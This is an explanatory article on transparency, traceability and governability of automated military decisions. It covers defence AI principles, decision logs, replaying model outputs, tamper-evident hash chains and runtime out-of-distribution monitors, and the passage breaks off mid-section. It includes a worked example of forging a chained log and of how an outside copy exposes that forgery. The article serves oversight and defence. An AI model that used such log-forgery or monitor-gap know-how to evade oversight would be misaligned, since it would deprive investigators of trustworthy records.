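# Transparency, Observability and Governability of Automated Decisions in Defence Systems

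## What it means to see into and govern an automated military decision

In a military setting, an automated decision is a classification, ranking, recommendation or action that a machine produces and that shapes what a force does, whether or not a person approves it. Armed forces use such decisions to identify vehicles in aerial images, rank possible targets, suggest courses of action and, in some weapons, choose what to fire at. Many newer systems rely on machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. This lets them do things for which nobody can write adequate rules, but after a wrong label or strike, an investigator may have every file and still not know why the machine produced that output.

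Engineers, lawyers and ministries discuss this difficulty using overlapping terms, including transparency, traceability, explainability and governability. These terms refer to different abilities, and a force can have one without having another.

### The decision chain

A machine's output is one link in a decision chain, the sequence that runs from a sensor or database through model output and human approval to an effect. In an air strike, for example, a drone's camera might take pictures, which software cuts into patches. A detector scores each patch and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. An analyst compares the alert with other intelligence, an officer nominates the object as a target, a commander approves it on a lawyer's advice, and a crew fires. An error at any link can pass through the rest of the chain, and its warning signs can be lost along the way. The commander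 may see the word "vehicle" on a map and never learn that the detector's score was barely over the threshold.

*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) separates three levels at which machines can contribute to military decisions: low-level work such as spotting enemy vehicles in an image, middle-level work such as finding patterns in movements or communications, and high-level analysis that gives leaders scenarios and recommendations. The paper focuses on the decision to go to war, where it identifies a problem that exists in milder form at the lower levels. If a detector labels a tractor as a tank, someone can inspect the wreck. If software recommends a pre-emptive attack, nobody can observe what would have happened without one, so the advice is close to unfalsifiable. The less people can learn from the outcome, the more they depend on what they can learn about how the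 advice was produced.

### Support, supervision and weapons that act alone

Decision-support software proposes or ranks options, and people approve or reject them. A supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it. An unsupervised one, such as a munition that has flown out of radio range, does the same, but nobody can override it.

Which rules apply to a system depends on whether it counts as software or a weapon. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers only weapons, so a program that ranks targets falls outside it, even if the program's list determines what a bomb hits. The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War (Harper, 2026), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an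 operator. This class includes supervised weapons. The definition dates from 2012; Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revised directive dropped the word "human" before "operator" but still defined an operator as a person. If an operator has chosen the target and the weapon only carries out the engagement, the department calls the weapon semi-autonomous.

These categories describe a way of using a weapon more than a piece of hardware, since one launcher can have both a semi-autonomous and an autonomous mode. People can also supervise a weapon less closely when they have less time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) describes a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, where the defences may have to open fire faster than a person could react. A missile at five times the speed of sound covers about 1.7 kilometres a second, so if the ship's radar picks it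 up at 20 kilometres, the crew has roughly 12 seconds before impact. The ministry holds that people can still exercise control by setting the system's operating limits beforehand, but it rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It leaves the amount of involvement to be decided case by case. In July 2026, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one could yet agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

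The safety of decision support depends on whether the person who must always approve can and will refuse. People tend to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias, so requiring approval may not make decision support the safest of these arrangements.

### Written rules and trained models

Older military automation runs on written rules. For example, a programmer might write a rule that raises an alarm for any aircraft that flies faster than 300 metres per second, is descending and returns no friendly identification code. An officer who doubts an alarm can read the rule that triggered it and dispute the speed threshold.

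A trained model is a long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and contains no such clause. Its output is f(x; θ), where x is the image and θ stands for all the parameters. Engineers typically start from random parameter values, run labelled examples through the formula and measure the error. An algorithm then calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts it in that direction. This cycle repeats many thousands of times.

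Each parameter has its value because that value, together with the others, lowered the error on the examples, not because somebody judged that tanks have turrets. A value of 0.0137 means nothing alone, because its effect depends on the other values and on the input image. Anyone with the file can redo the whole calculation exactly and still be unable to tell whether the model responded to the outline of a tank or to the churned mud beside it. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, which an independent committee wrote for the Pentagon in 2019, describe this as the "black box" problem, in which people cannot understand how the system reached a particular conclusion.

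*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) contrasts automation, which applies fixed rules and gives deterministic results, with autonomous systems, which derive decisions from data and often become opaque. The contrast is slightly overstated, because a model can be as repeatable as a rule once engineers freeze its parameters, and a rule book with ten thousand interacting clauses is also hard to understand. A trained model differs from the rule book in that a reader could not interpret any of its parts as a reason for a decision.

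### Five questions about one system

The main terms are easiest to keep apart by the question that each one answers.

| Term | Question | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Who may know what? | The degree to which a given person can get and understand the information that their role requires |
| Observability | What state is it in now? | The degree to which people can infer a system's internal condition from the signals it gives out while it runs |
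| Traceability | Where did this output come from? | The ability to follow an output back to the data, model version, settings and people that produced it |
| Explanation | Why this output? | An account of which factors produced the output and what would have changed it |
| Governability | Can we stop it in time? | The ability to keep a system within set limits, detect unintended behaviour, and disengage or deactivate it in time |

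The information that makes a system transparent depends on who needs to understand it. A test engineer may need the training data, which would overwhelm a gun crew. *Integrators at War* adds a group that discussions of developers and users tend to miss, the integrators who fit a system into an existing organisation and have to understand both sides. *Understanding for AI in UK Defence*, a training card produced with the British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, suggests giving operators summarised risk assessments when full disclosure would be too much to make sense of.

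An explanation can be clear and plausible but wrong. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what drove the model's output.

Some invented cases show how a system can have one of the five properties without the others. Suppose a lawyer who reviews purchases receives the design papers and test results for a target-ranking program, in a form she can follow. The program is transparent for her role. It may still run overnight with no status display, keep no record of which data produced which list, attach no reasons, and send the list onward before anyone arrives in the morning.

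Suppose a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until it dives on a target, radios its battery charge, navigation fix and sensor health to the manufacturer's engineers many times a second. The engineers can infer its condition very well from this data, but the unit that launched it cannot read the manufacturer's format. Nobody saves the data, and none of it helps explain why the munition selects one target over another. The munition also accepts no recall command.

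A system can be traceable without having the other properties. Suppose a labelling service records the image number, the model version, the threshold and the name of the analyst who accepted the label with every output. A year later, an auditor can trace any label back to its origin. But the record does not explain why the image received its score, the analyst never had access to the record or to any sign of the software's condition, and the audit comes too late to stop a strike based on the label.

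An explanation can also exist without any means of monitoring or controlling the system. Researchers with a laboratory copy of a detector might establish that one patch raised an alert because of an exhaust plume, and that the score would have fallen below the threshold without it. But the soldiers using the fielded copy never receive that finding, and their copy has no status display, records or off switch.

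Governability is the hardest property to isolate because it includes noticing that something is wrong. But a drone can carry a simple separate device that compares its position with a permitted area and cuts the engine at the border. This works even if nobody can read the drone's condition or trace or explain its outputs, but it does not stop the drone from attacking a wrong target inside the area.

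### Why more data may not help

Control engineering, the discipline behind autopilots and thermostats, defines observability exactly. Engineers describe a system by its state x, a list of n numbers that changes over time according to dx/dt = Ax, and by its sensor readings y = Cx. The matrix A determines how the state changes, and the matrix C determines how the readings depend on the state. The system is observable if the readings over some finite period uniquely determine its starting state.

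Rudolf Kalman, the engineer who introduced the concept of observability around 1960, also gave a test for it. His test stacks the matrices C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ into one tall matrix. The system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning n independent rows. The reading gives Cx, its rate of change gives CAx, and the rate of change of that gives CA²x, so each row provides one equation about the unknown state x. Determining n unknowns takes n independent equations, and higher powers of A never add another independent equation.

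A vehicle moving along a straight road at constant velocity has the state (position, velocity). Its position changes at a rate equal to its velocity, and its velocity does not change, so the matrix A has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0).

| Sensor measures | C | CA | Rank | Observable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | Yes |
| Velocity | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | No |

An observer who reads a vehicle's position as 100 metres and, a second later, as 105 metres knows where the vehicle is and that it is moving at 5 metres per second. An observer who reads only its velocity gets 5, 5, 5 and so on, and cannot tell whether the vehicle started at the 100-metre mark or ten kilometres down the road, no matter how many readings they take. A more accurate or faster speedometer would not help, but a single position reading would show where the vehicle is.

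The rank test applies to linear systems, and large trained models are not linear, so the example is only an analogy for them. Suppose dust has covered a drone's lens and the detector still gives confident scores. If the scores look the same with and without dust, a monitor that streams them a thousand times a second cannot reveal the problem, like the speedometer in the example. The crew needs a different signal, such as image contrast.

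The analogy also has a limit, because a full record of a system's state can leave its decision unexplained. Engineers can copy every internal number of a digital model as it runs, which gives them complete access to its state in the control engineer's sense. But the reason for a decision is not among those numbers. It is a claim about which features of the input made the difference, and someone has to work that out by analysis or experiment.

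### The same ideas in official principles

Defence institutions have included versions of these abilities in short lists of principles, but their terms differ. In the United States, the Defense Innovation Board proposed in October 2019, after a 15-month study, that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The US Department of Defense adopted all five principles, with edits, in February 2020. *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* gives the final wording.

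"Traceable", in that wording, means that relevant personnel have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation, with methods, data sources and documentation that auditors can examine. The Defense Innovation Board had written "technical experts", which the department changed to "relevant personnel", a term that can include commanders and operators. Neither version requires that a particular output be traceable to its inputs, so a programme with excellent design documents and no record of individual outputs could arguably comply. The Board had gone further in its longer supporting document, where it discussed logs of who used a system and for what purpose, and automatic probing with hypothetical cases to build a history of the system's behaviour.

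The edits to "governable" matter more. The Board wanted systems that could detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption, and that allowed for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" if they showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The department kept "the ability to disengage or deactivate" but cut "human or automated" and "escalatory". It did not explain the cuts when it announced the principles.

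The lost phrase had settled an argument over whether people should be able to turn off a weapon after activation. According to Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*, the Board debated this in public, given that a weapon slow enough for human intervention would often be pointless. It concluded that an off switch was necessary, but that it might have to trip without human action. The Board did not insist that every AI system allow complete shutdown. It reasoned that forces already use weapons without AI that nobody can call back after a certain point, and that a higher bar for AI could constrain the department. The adopted sentence does not specify who or what must disengage the system. On its face, it allows both a button that no operator could press in time and an automatic cut-off that no operator could overrule.

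NATO combines "Explainability and Traceability" in one principle. Its members commit to AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", using review methods, sources and procedures, and verification by the alliance or national bodies. Despite the heading, the text does not require an explanation of individual outputs. The "Governability" principle closely follows the American wording and adds "appropriate human-machine interaction". Both belong to a set of six principles from 2021, all of which NATO listed again when it revised its AI strategy.

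Britain has no principle called governability. Its Ministry of Defence places human control under "responsibility", where it requires clearly defined means of control throughout a system's life. Under "understanding", it requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and designers to build in ways to make this possible. The ministry acknowledges more frankly than the others that some machine-learning systems are difficult to explain fully, so it asks for the ability to audit "either the systems or their outputs" to a level that satisfies those formally responsible. This wording allows an audit of outputs alone. An auditor who checks a thousand outputs against the truth learns how often the system errs, but may learn nothing about why it erred in a particular case.

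In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, argued that such mixed terms cause practical trouble, because an engineer negotiating a contract needs each word to mean one thing. The group wanted the Pentagon to adopt most of the vocabulary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. That vocabulary separates explainability, which represents the mechanism behind an output, from interpretability, which conveys what the output means to the person using it. The group would have kept "traceable" as a distinctively military term and folded "governable" into "safe". Keeping "traceable" is easier to accept than folding "governable" into "safe", because a weapon can be safe in the sense that it rarely failed in testing and still have no means of being stopped when it does fail.

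None of these lists has a separate heading for observability, but the American implementing documents address it. The US Department of Defense's *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (2021) calls for a testing framework with real-time monitoring and "algorithm confidence metrics", and the 2023 weapons directive requires interfaces that give operators "transparent feedback on system status". None of the three sets of principles specifies how quickly humans must be able to intervene, which is the main concern for a crew with 12 seconds.

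### A detector with 244 alerts

In a hypothetical example, a drone's vehicle detector examines 10,000 image patches on each mission, 50 of which contain a military vehicle. The detector finds 90% of these patches and falsely flags 2% of the others.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the patch | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No vehicle in the patch | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

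Of the 244 alerts, 45 are right, or 18%, which surprises people who have just heard "90%" and "2%". The figure is low because of the base rate, the proportion of patches that contain a vehicle. Empty patches outnumber the others by 199 to 1, so even a 2% error rate on them produces far more false alerts than correct ones. If 500 of the 10,000 patches held vehicles, the same detector with the same settings would give 450 correct alerts and 190 false ones, and 70% of its alerts would be right. A change of terrain can therefore change how often alerts are right, even if the software stays the same.

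Overall accuracy hides the problem. The detector classifies 9,796 of the 10,000 patches correctly, about 98%, but a detector that never raised an alert would reach 99.5%. To judge how far to trust an alert, the analyst needs to know that only about 18% of alerts are correct. An analyst who sees only alerts also cannot identify the five missed vehicles, because they are among the 9,756 patches that raised none.

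## What a decision log records and what it can reconstruct

A decision log is a time-stamped record of inputs, versions, outputs and human actions. An investigator depends on it to find the five vehicles the detector missed, or to learn why it flagged an empty field. Some logs only prove that a decision took place, while others contain enough to rerun the decision on the same data and get the same result.

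### What each field is for

The table gives an invented log entry for one of the drone's alerts.

| Field | Example | What an investigator can settle with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input, raw or hashed | The image patch itself, or a fingerprint of it | What the model received |
| Sensor state | Zoom 4×, altitude 2,100 m, lens heater off | Whether the camera was working properly |
| Synchronised time | 14:02:07.315, error under 10 milliseconds | The order of events on different machines |
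| Model and data versions | Fingerprint of the model file, edition of the target database | Which software and data produced the output |
| Settings | Alert threshold 0.60 | Why this score became an alert |
| Full output scores | Military vehicle 0.61, tractor 0.37, other 0.02 | How close the call was |
| Alternatives considered | Three other objects, ranked lower | What the software passed over |
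| Operator's screen | Red box labelled "vehicle", no score | What the operator could have known |
| Operator's action and timing | Analyst 14 accepted after 4 seconds | Who decided, and how quickly |
| Effect | Impact at 14:14, coordinates, damage report | What the decision led to |

A decision log can store the raw input or a hash of it. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single pixel of an image gives a completely different string. If someone later produces an image and says that the model received it, an investigator can check by hashing the image and comparing the result with the log. But nobody can reconstruct an image from its hash, so a log that holds only hashes is of little use once the images are gone.

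Each recorded time needs an error figure because the camera, the analyst's workstation and the weapon have separate clocks. If two clocks disagree by two seconds, a car moving at 15 metres a second is 30 metres from where the combined record puts it. An investigator may also be unable to tell whether a warning appeared before or after the operator pressed "accept". Recording data versions matters most for software that ranks targets, because people keep editing the databases it uses. Anyone who queries the database a month later sees the corrected entry, while the software may have used the old one.

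Investigators need logs because witnesses can misremember events. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the ship's computer readouts confirmed a civilian transponder signal, while several of the crew remembered identifying the aircraft as an F-14 fighter. Some remembered a military signal. Crew members also reported that the aircraft was descending, when it was climbing. The readouts show what data the ship had. To judge one operator's decision, an investigator also needs to know which of those data were on that operator's display.

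The four seconds in the table are also evidence, because that is too little time for the analyst to have compared the alert with another source, even if the analyst ticked a box confirming the comparison. All these fields need a shared identifier, so that anyone who opens the target file also finds the image, the scores and any doubts an analyst wrote down. In the case of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, one analyst's note had no such link.

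### Running a decision again

Devitt and colleagues were reporting on an Australian defence workshop, whose participants wanted organisations to be able to "rewind" a decision after a bad outcome. With software this can mean a literal replay:

1. The investigator retrieves the exact numbers that entered the model. Software usually crops, resizes and brightens a picture first, so the original photograph is enough only if that software has survived as well.
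2. The investigator restores the model file, checks its hash against the log, and restores the settings, the supporting software and, if possible, the same type of processor.
3. The investigator restores whatever the system had retained from earlier inputs. A tracker that has followed a vehicle for a minute treats the next frame differently from one that has just started.
4. The investigator sets the random-number generator to its logged starting value, called the seed.
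5. The investigator runs the model and compares the new score with the logged one.

If the scores agree, the investigator has a working copy of the decision and can experiment on it, for instance by painting out the mud beside the vehicle and running the model again. How closely the scores must agree is a matter of choice. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness Properties Annex* (2025) defines reproducibility to include "similar results according to specified similarity criteria". A tolerance of 0.002 is harmless for a score of 0.95, but with the same tolerance a score of 0.601 could count as reproduced even though the new run gave 0.599 and raised no alert.

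A replay fails if any step lacks the data or software version it originally used. The drone may have overwritten the frame, or nobody may have saved the feed from a second sensor. If the resizing software has been updated, the new version may round pixel values differently.

Models can change quickly in war. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper by a working group from ministries, industry and research, describes an enemy who covers anti-aircraft batteries with vegetation overnight. The detector can no longer recognise them reliably, so engineers retrain it before the next mission. If they overwrite the old model, nobody can replay the previous day's decisions. The paper's annex lists the check of computing a model's hash after training and comparing it before each run. A logged hash identifies a model but cannot restore a lost one, so the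 unit must also keep every version it has used.

The laboratory's copy may not be an adequate replacement for the installed model. To fit a model onto a small computer, engineers often delete some of its parameters and store the rest with fewer digits. If the stored values can only be multiples of 1/128, a parameter of 0.0137 becomes 0.0156. The white paper warns that such changes can make the installed model deviate from the trained one.

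Even the right file may give slightly different results from run to run. Computers round after each operation, so the order of a sum can affect the answer. In the common 32-bit number format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor divides a model's sums among many parallel units and may add up the partial results in whatever order they arrive. The differences are usually tiny, but they can move a score from 0.5999999 to 0.6000001, which is enough to raise an alert if the threshold is 0.60. Engineers can force a fixed order, though this often slows the computation. According to the white paper, manufacturers are likely to find it hard to demonstrate to certifiers that equipment with such processors is deterministic.

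Some software also makes random choices on purpose. A route planner may simulate a few hundred random routes and recommend the best one, and a language model typically draws each word at random from the likely candidates. A computer can repeat the same draws if the log includes the seed, the number used to start the random sequence. Without it, investigators can only run the software many times and count how often the disputed recommendation appears. If it appears in 3 runs out of 100, they know it was unusual, but they have not reconstructed how it arose.

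A log can be useful even if it does not allow a replay. The labelling service in the earlier example could still prove who accepted which label after someone had deleted the image and the model. A successful replay only reproduces the score, and finding the reason for that score takes further experiments.

### Showing that nobody altered the log

Investigators also need to know that nobody has rewritten the log since the event. A common safeguard is to chain the records, so that each one's hash depends on the hash before it. The principle works even with a toy hash, calculated by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the new record's number, and keeping the last two digits. The chain starts from 10.

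| Record | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detector's score, in hundredths | 61 | 7 × 10 + 61 = 131 | 31 |
| 2. Seconds until the analyst accepted | 4 | 7 × 31 + 4 = 221 | 21 |
| 3. Minutes from acceptance to impact | 12 | 7 × 21 + 12 = 159 | 59 |

If someone later changes the score from 61 to 91 to make the alert look stronger, anyone who checks record 1 will calculate a hash of 61 instead of the stored 31. The forger can remove this mismatch by recalculating the whole chain, which gives the hashes 61, 31 and 29. But an inspector outside the unit who received the original final hash, 59, on the day can see that the log has changed. Without that outside copy, a forger could replace the entire chain or cut off its last records, and what remained would still be consistent.

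The toy hash is easy to defeat, since replacing 61 with 161 gives the same result. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 64 hexadecimal digits and is designed to make finding such a substitute infeasible.

An intact chain proves that the entries have not changed since the inspector received the hash, but not that they were true or that the log was complete. If a misaligned camera supplied the wrong coordinates, the chain protects the wrong coordinates, and a warning that the software never wrote down leaves no gap in the chain. Engineers can expose longer interruptions in logging by making the system write a short "still running" entry every second. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard that the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) put out for comment in May 2026, counts an expected change that does not occur as an event, so a missing "still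 running" entry would itself be an event to log.

### What fits down the radio link

Video makes it difficult to save everything, which would be the simplest policy. An uncompressed colour frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, at 3 bytes a pixel, takes up 6.2 megabytes. At 30 frames a second, an hour of video takes up about 670 gigabytes. A radio link of 10 megabits a second carries 4.5 gigabytes an hour, so sending that hour of video would take more than six days.

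Compression can shrink the video enough to fit, but usually by discarding detail that people hardly notice. A detector that worked on the raw frames may score the compressed ones differently, in which case the replay would not reproduce the original result. Storing the raw video on board takes 5.4 terabytes for an eight-hour flight. A large drone can carry that much storage and bring it home, but a munition destroys its stored data when it hits its target.

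Engineers therefore record selectively, and each method of selection biases the log differently. Event-triggered recording saves data when something happens, such as an alert. The system continuously overwrites a short buffer and saves its contents when triggered, so the log includes the seconds before the event. If the vehicle detector's patches measure 224 by 224 pixels, each takes up 150 kilobytes, and the patches for all 244 alerts from a mission total 37 megabytes, which takes about half a minute to send over the link. But the log omits the five vehicles the detector missed, so a force that uses such logs to evaluate or retrain its detector will not see the detector's misses.

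Random sampling corrects this bias over many missions. If the drone also saves a random 1% of the patches without an alert, that adds about 98 patches a mission, but the chance that they include any of the five missed vehicles is only about 5%. After 100 missions the sample should contain about 5 of the 500 missed vehicles, and someone has to check some 9,750 patches to find them. This gives a rough estimate of how often the detector misses vehicles, but it will almost never help an investigator work out what happened on a particular day.

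On-board summaries save the most space but hide brief failures. Suppose the drone reports its average image contrast once an hour. The contrast is normally 0.60, but mud on the lens lowers it to 0.10 for two minutes. The hourly average is then 0.58, too close to normal for anyone to notice. Reporting the minimum as well would reveal the problem, but only if someone had anticipated this kind of failure and included the minimum in the summary.

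The scores take little storage. Three 4-byte scores for each of 10,000 patches total 120 kilobytes, which the link carries in a tenth of a second. A force that receives every score can request the patches that fell just short of the threshold from the drone before the drone overwrites them. This still misses any vehicle that the detector scored near zero.

### Lost aircraft, jammed links and separated records

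When a drone crashes, its log may be lost, so the surviving logs underrepresent flights that went wrong. A partial remedy is to send the smallest and most important records first. A one-kilobyte text record of the scores, versions and times takes less than a second to send, even over a slow link of 9,600 bits per second, and the images can follow if the aircraft returns.

Jamming forces the drone to store its records until the link recovers. If the memory fills up, the software must either overwrite the oldest records, which may include the target selection, or discard the newest, which may include the strike. The ground station should log the interruption so that nobody later assumes there was nothing to warn about because no warnings arrived. An enemy may also recover a crashed drone and learn from its log what the force was looking for, so the records need encryption.

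A log can also mislead by including information in a way that suggests operators had it when they did not. The European Defence Agency's *Use Cases for AI in Defence Annex* (2025) describes a network of radars, cameras and microphones in which a failure or lost connection can cut operators off from some of the sensors. If a disconnected camera later delivers its stored video, an investigator who sees it beside the other data may conclude that the operators ignored it. The log therefore needs to show when each item arrived as well as when the sensor recorded it.

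Secrecy can divide a record that is otherwise complete. The drone's images may be on one network and the intercepted message that drew attention to the building on a more restricted one, while a contractor holds the training data. Perhaps no single investigator has clearance for all three. A shared random identifier can connect the parts without disclosing their content. The less restricted log can also hold a hash of the secret record, so someone with clearance can later confirm that the record existed and has not changed. The program should mix a secret random value into this hash. Otherwise, if the record contains only "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and see which matches.

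NATO is pursuing a broader solution, which the European Defence Agency's use cases call data-centric security. Each piece of encrypted data carries labels that describe it and control who may open it. This could reduce the number of separate networks, but the agency notes that finding and labelling the huge quantities of existing data is costly and error-prone. Some information will stay secret in any case. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024) suggests that a force that cannot disclose information could at least disclose the criteria it uses to weigh transparency against secrecy and military necessity. That would help outsiders judge the policy but would not help an investigator put together the records of a single strike.

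### Flight recorders and the "ethical black box"

Aviation solved several of these problems decades ago. US rules require newer airliners to record at least 88 kinds of measurement, such as airspeed, control positions and engine thrust, and to keep the last 25 hours of data. The recorder's case can survive a crash and a fire, and a beacon helps searchers find it under water. Investigators who do not work for the airline then analyse the data.

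A common flight recorder format stores 1,024 numbers of 12 bits each second, so 25 hours come to 138 megabytes, less than one second of the raw video described above. Investigators can also use aerodynamics to calculate how an aircraft should respond when the elevator on its tail moves, then compare that with the recorded motion. They have no comparable theory for predicting how a trained detector should respond to a slightly darker patch of mud. They can find out by rerunning the model, but this requires the image and the model file, and a flight recorder stores nothing like either.

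In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they named the ethical black box. It would continuously record the robot's sensor data and relevant internal states, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot had caused an accident. This works well for a robot whose software chooses between a few named actions, because the recorder can store each option and its score. The internal states of a large neural network aren't labelled in this way, so recording them would explain much less. A military version would also have to be protected against enemies trying to destroy or read it.

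### What the EU requires and what defence guidance asks for

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include many used in policing, border control and employment. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The Act as adopted also requires the companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

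The duty does not apply yet because an amending regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cooley, that regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those that are part of products covered by EU safety law.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private firm. The Act therefore does not require logging for a targeting program. The exclusion does not cover civilian uses of the same system, so the Act can apply if a border police force takes over an army's surveillance software.

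The planned European standard would require less than a replay. In connection with Article 12, CEN defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account" of how the system was functioning. This account is sufficient if an authority or the supplier can verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A detector that mistook a tractor for a tank could still pass this check, because the approved version was running and was being used to detect vehicles, as intended. The draft also ties the storage period to the possible damage. If the harm from a hazard would be irreversible, the supplier must ensure that the logs last until people can identify and attribute the harm. This rule is more useful for defence than a fixed six months because military investigations can start long after a strike.

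Defence guidance is less specific about what a log should contain. The European Defence Agency defines traceability as the capability to track data and events from development to decommissioning. It names "Implement AI logging" as one of six ways to measure traceability, but lists no fields under that heading. A workshop report by Devitt and colleagues, which does not represent official Australian policy, gives more detail. It suggests that records can cover the systems involved, the chain of causes, and the people and machines that took part in a decision. It adds that forces should keep a record of the assumptions behind a system and the history of its training and testing. Neither document mentions the operator's screen or the timing of the operator's response in these passages.

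Civilian buyers have a shorter list that is easier to put into a contract. In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) propose that public bodies require suppliers to log inputs, outputs and rationales, trace model versions and configurations, attribute actions to people and components, and give auditors access. In one of their examples, the system must log both the machine's recommendation and the final human decision. A defence ministry could adopt that clause almost unchanged and would then know how often its officers overrule the software. It would still have to decide how auditors should use the records, and Blanchard and colleagues found little discussion of this in defence guidelines.

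## Detecting unfamiliar inputs, drift and unreliable confidence in operation

Investigators use a decision log after the event, but during a mission the crew needs to know whether the detector still works in the current location and weather. They often cannot check its labels against what was actually there, because in war confirmation often comes late or not at all. A unit may learn what a vehicle was only when someone reaches the wreck, and nobody goes out to inspect the thousands of patches that raised no alert. The cases that do get checked are a biased sample, because forces mostly examine what they have already struck.

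A runtime monitor, a program that checks another program while it runs, therefore has to judge reliability from the model's inputs and outputs alone. Testing before deployment cannot replace this monitoring. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) point out that a model can reach level 7 on the Pentagon's nine-level readiness scale, the level for a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs outside its training data. Their example is a target recogniser that works in clear weather but fails in fog or against camouflage.

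A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built and tested on and the data it receives in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) contrasts a sudden shift, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse where a robot works, with a slow one, such as plants growing around a farm robot. The review concludes that a monitor has to detect both single unusual inputs and shifts that appear only across many inputs, which require different mathematical methods.

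### Scoring one image at a time

Out-of-distribution detection flags individual inputs that are unlike the model's training data. A monitor scores how unusual each image is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Most methods save computation by reusing values the classifier has already produced.

A classifier's last layer produces one number for each class, called a logit and written fᵢ(x). The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each exp(fᵢ(x)) by the sum of exp(fⱼ(x)) over all classes. The simplest monitor raises an alarm if the largest probability is low. For the logged alert with scores of 0.61, 0.37 and 0.02, it would check 0.61.

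This method discards useful information, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Two patches can have the same probabilities even though the evidence for every class is much weaker in one of them. The energy score keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −T log Σ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

The sum runs over all classes, and T is a constant called the temperature, usually 1. A higher energy means a more unusual input.

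| | Logits (vehicle, tractor, other) | Largest probability | Energy, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 10, 5, 2 | 0.993 | −10.0 |
| Patch B | 5, 0, −3 | 0.993 | −5.0 |

A monitor that uses the largest probability cannot distinguish these patches, but one that uses energy with a threshold of −7 accepts patch A and flags patch B.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score and gave a real example of such a pair. They trained a network on small photographs of ten kinds of object. Its largest probability was 100% for a familiar photograph and 99% for a picture of a house number, which belonged to none of its classes. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11. They also tested six collections of unfamiliar images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones. On average, the monitor wrongly accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images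 when it used the largest probability and 33% when it used energy. On a collection of textures, however, energy separated familiar from unfamiliar images less well overall than the largest probability did.

A third method measures distance in feature space. Just before the last layer, the network represents each image as a list of numbers called features, and training images of one class tend to form a cluster. The monitor calculates how far a new image lies from the nearest cluster, usually with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the cluster's shape. Suppose a cluster centred on (0, 0) has a standard deviation of 1 in the first feature and 5 in the second, with no correlation between them. An image at (3, 0) is three standard deviations from the centre, while an image at (0, 5) is only one, even though it is farther away in straight-line distance.

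### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tried such monitors on aerial photographs. They trained three networks to classify scenes from one public collection and tested them on two others, using only the classes the collections shared. The photographs differed in geography and in how they were taken. In the hardest case, the smallest network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%.

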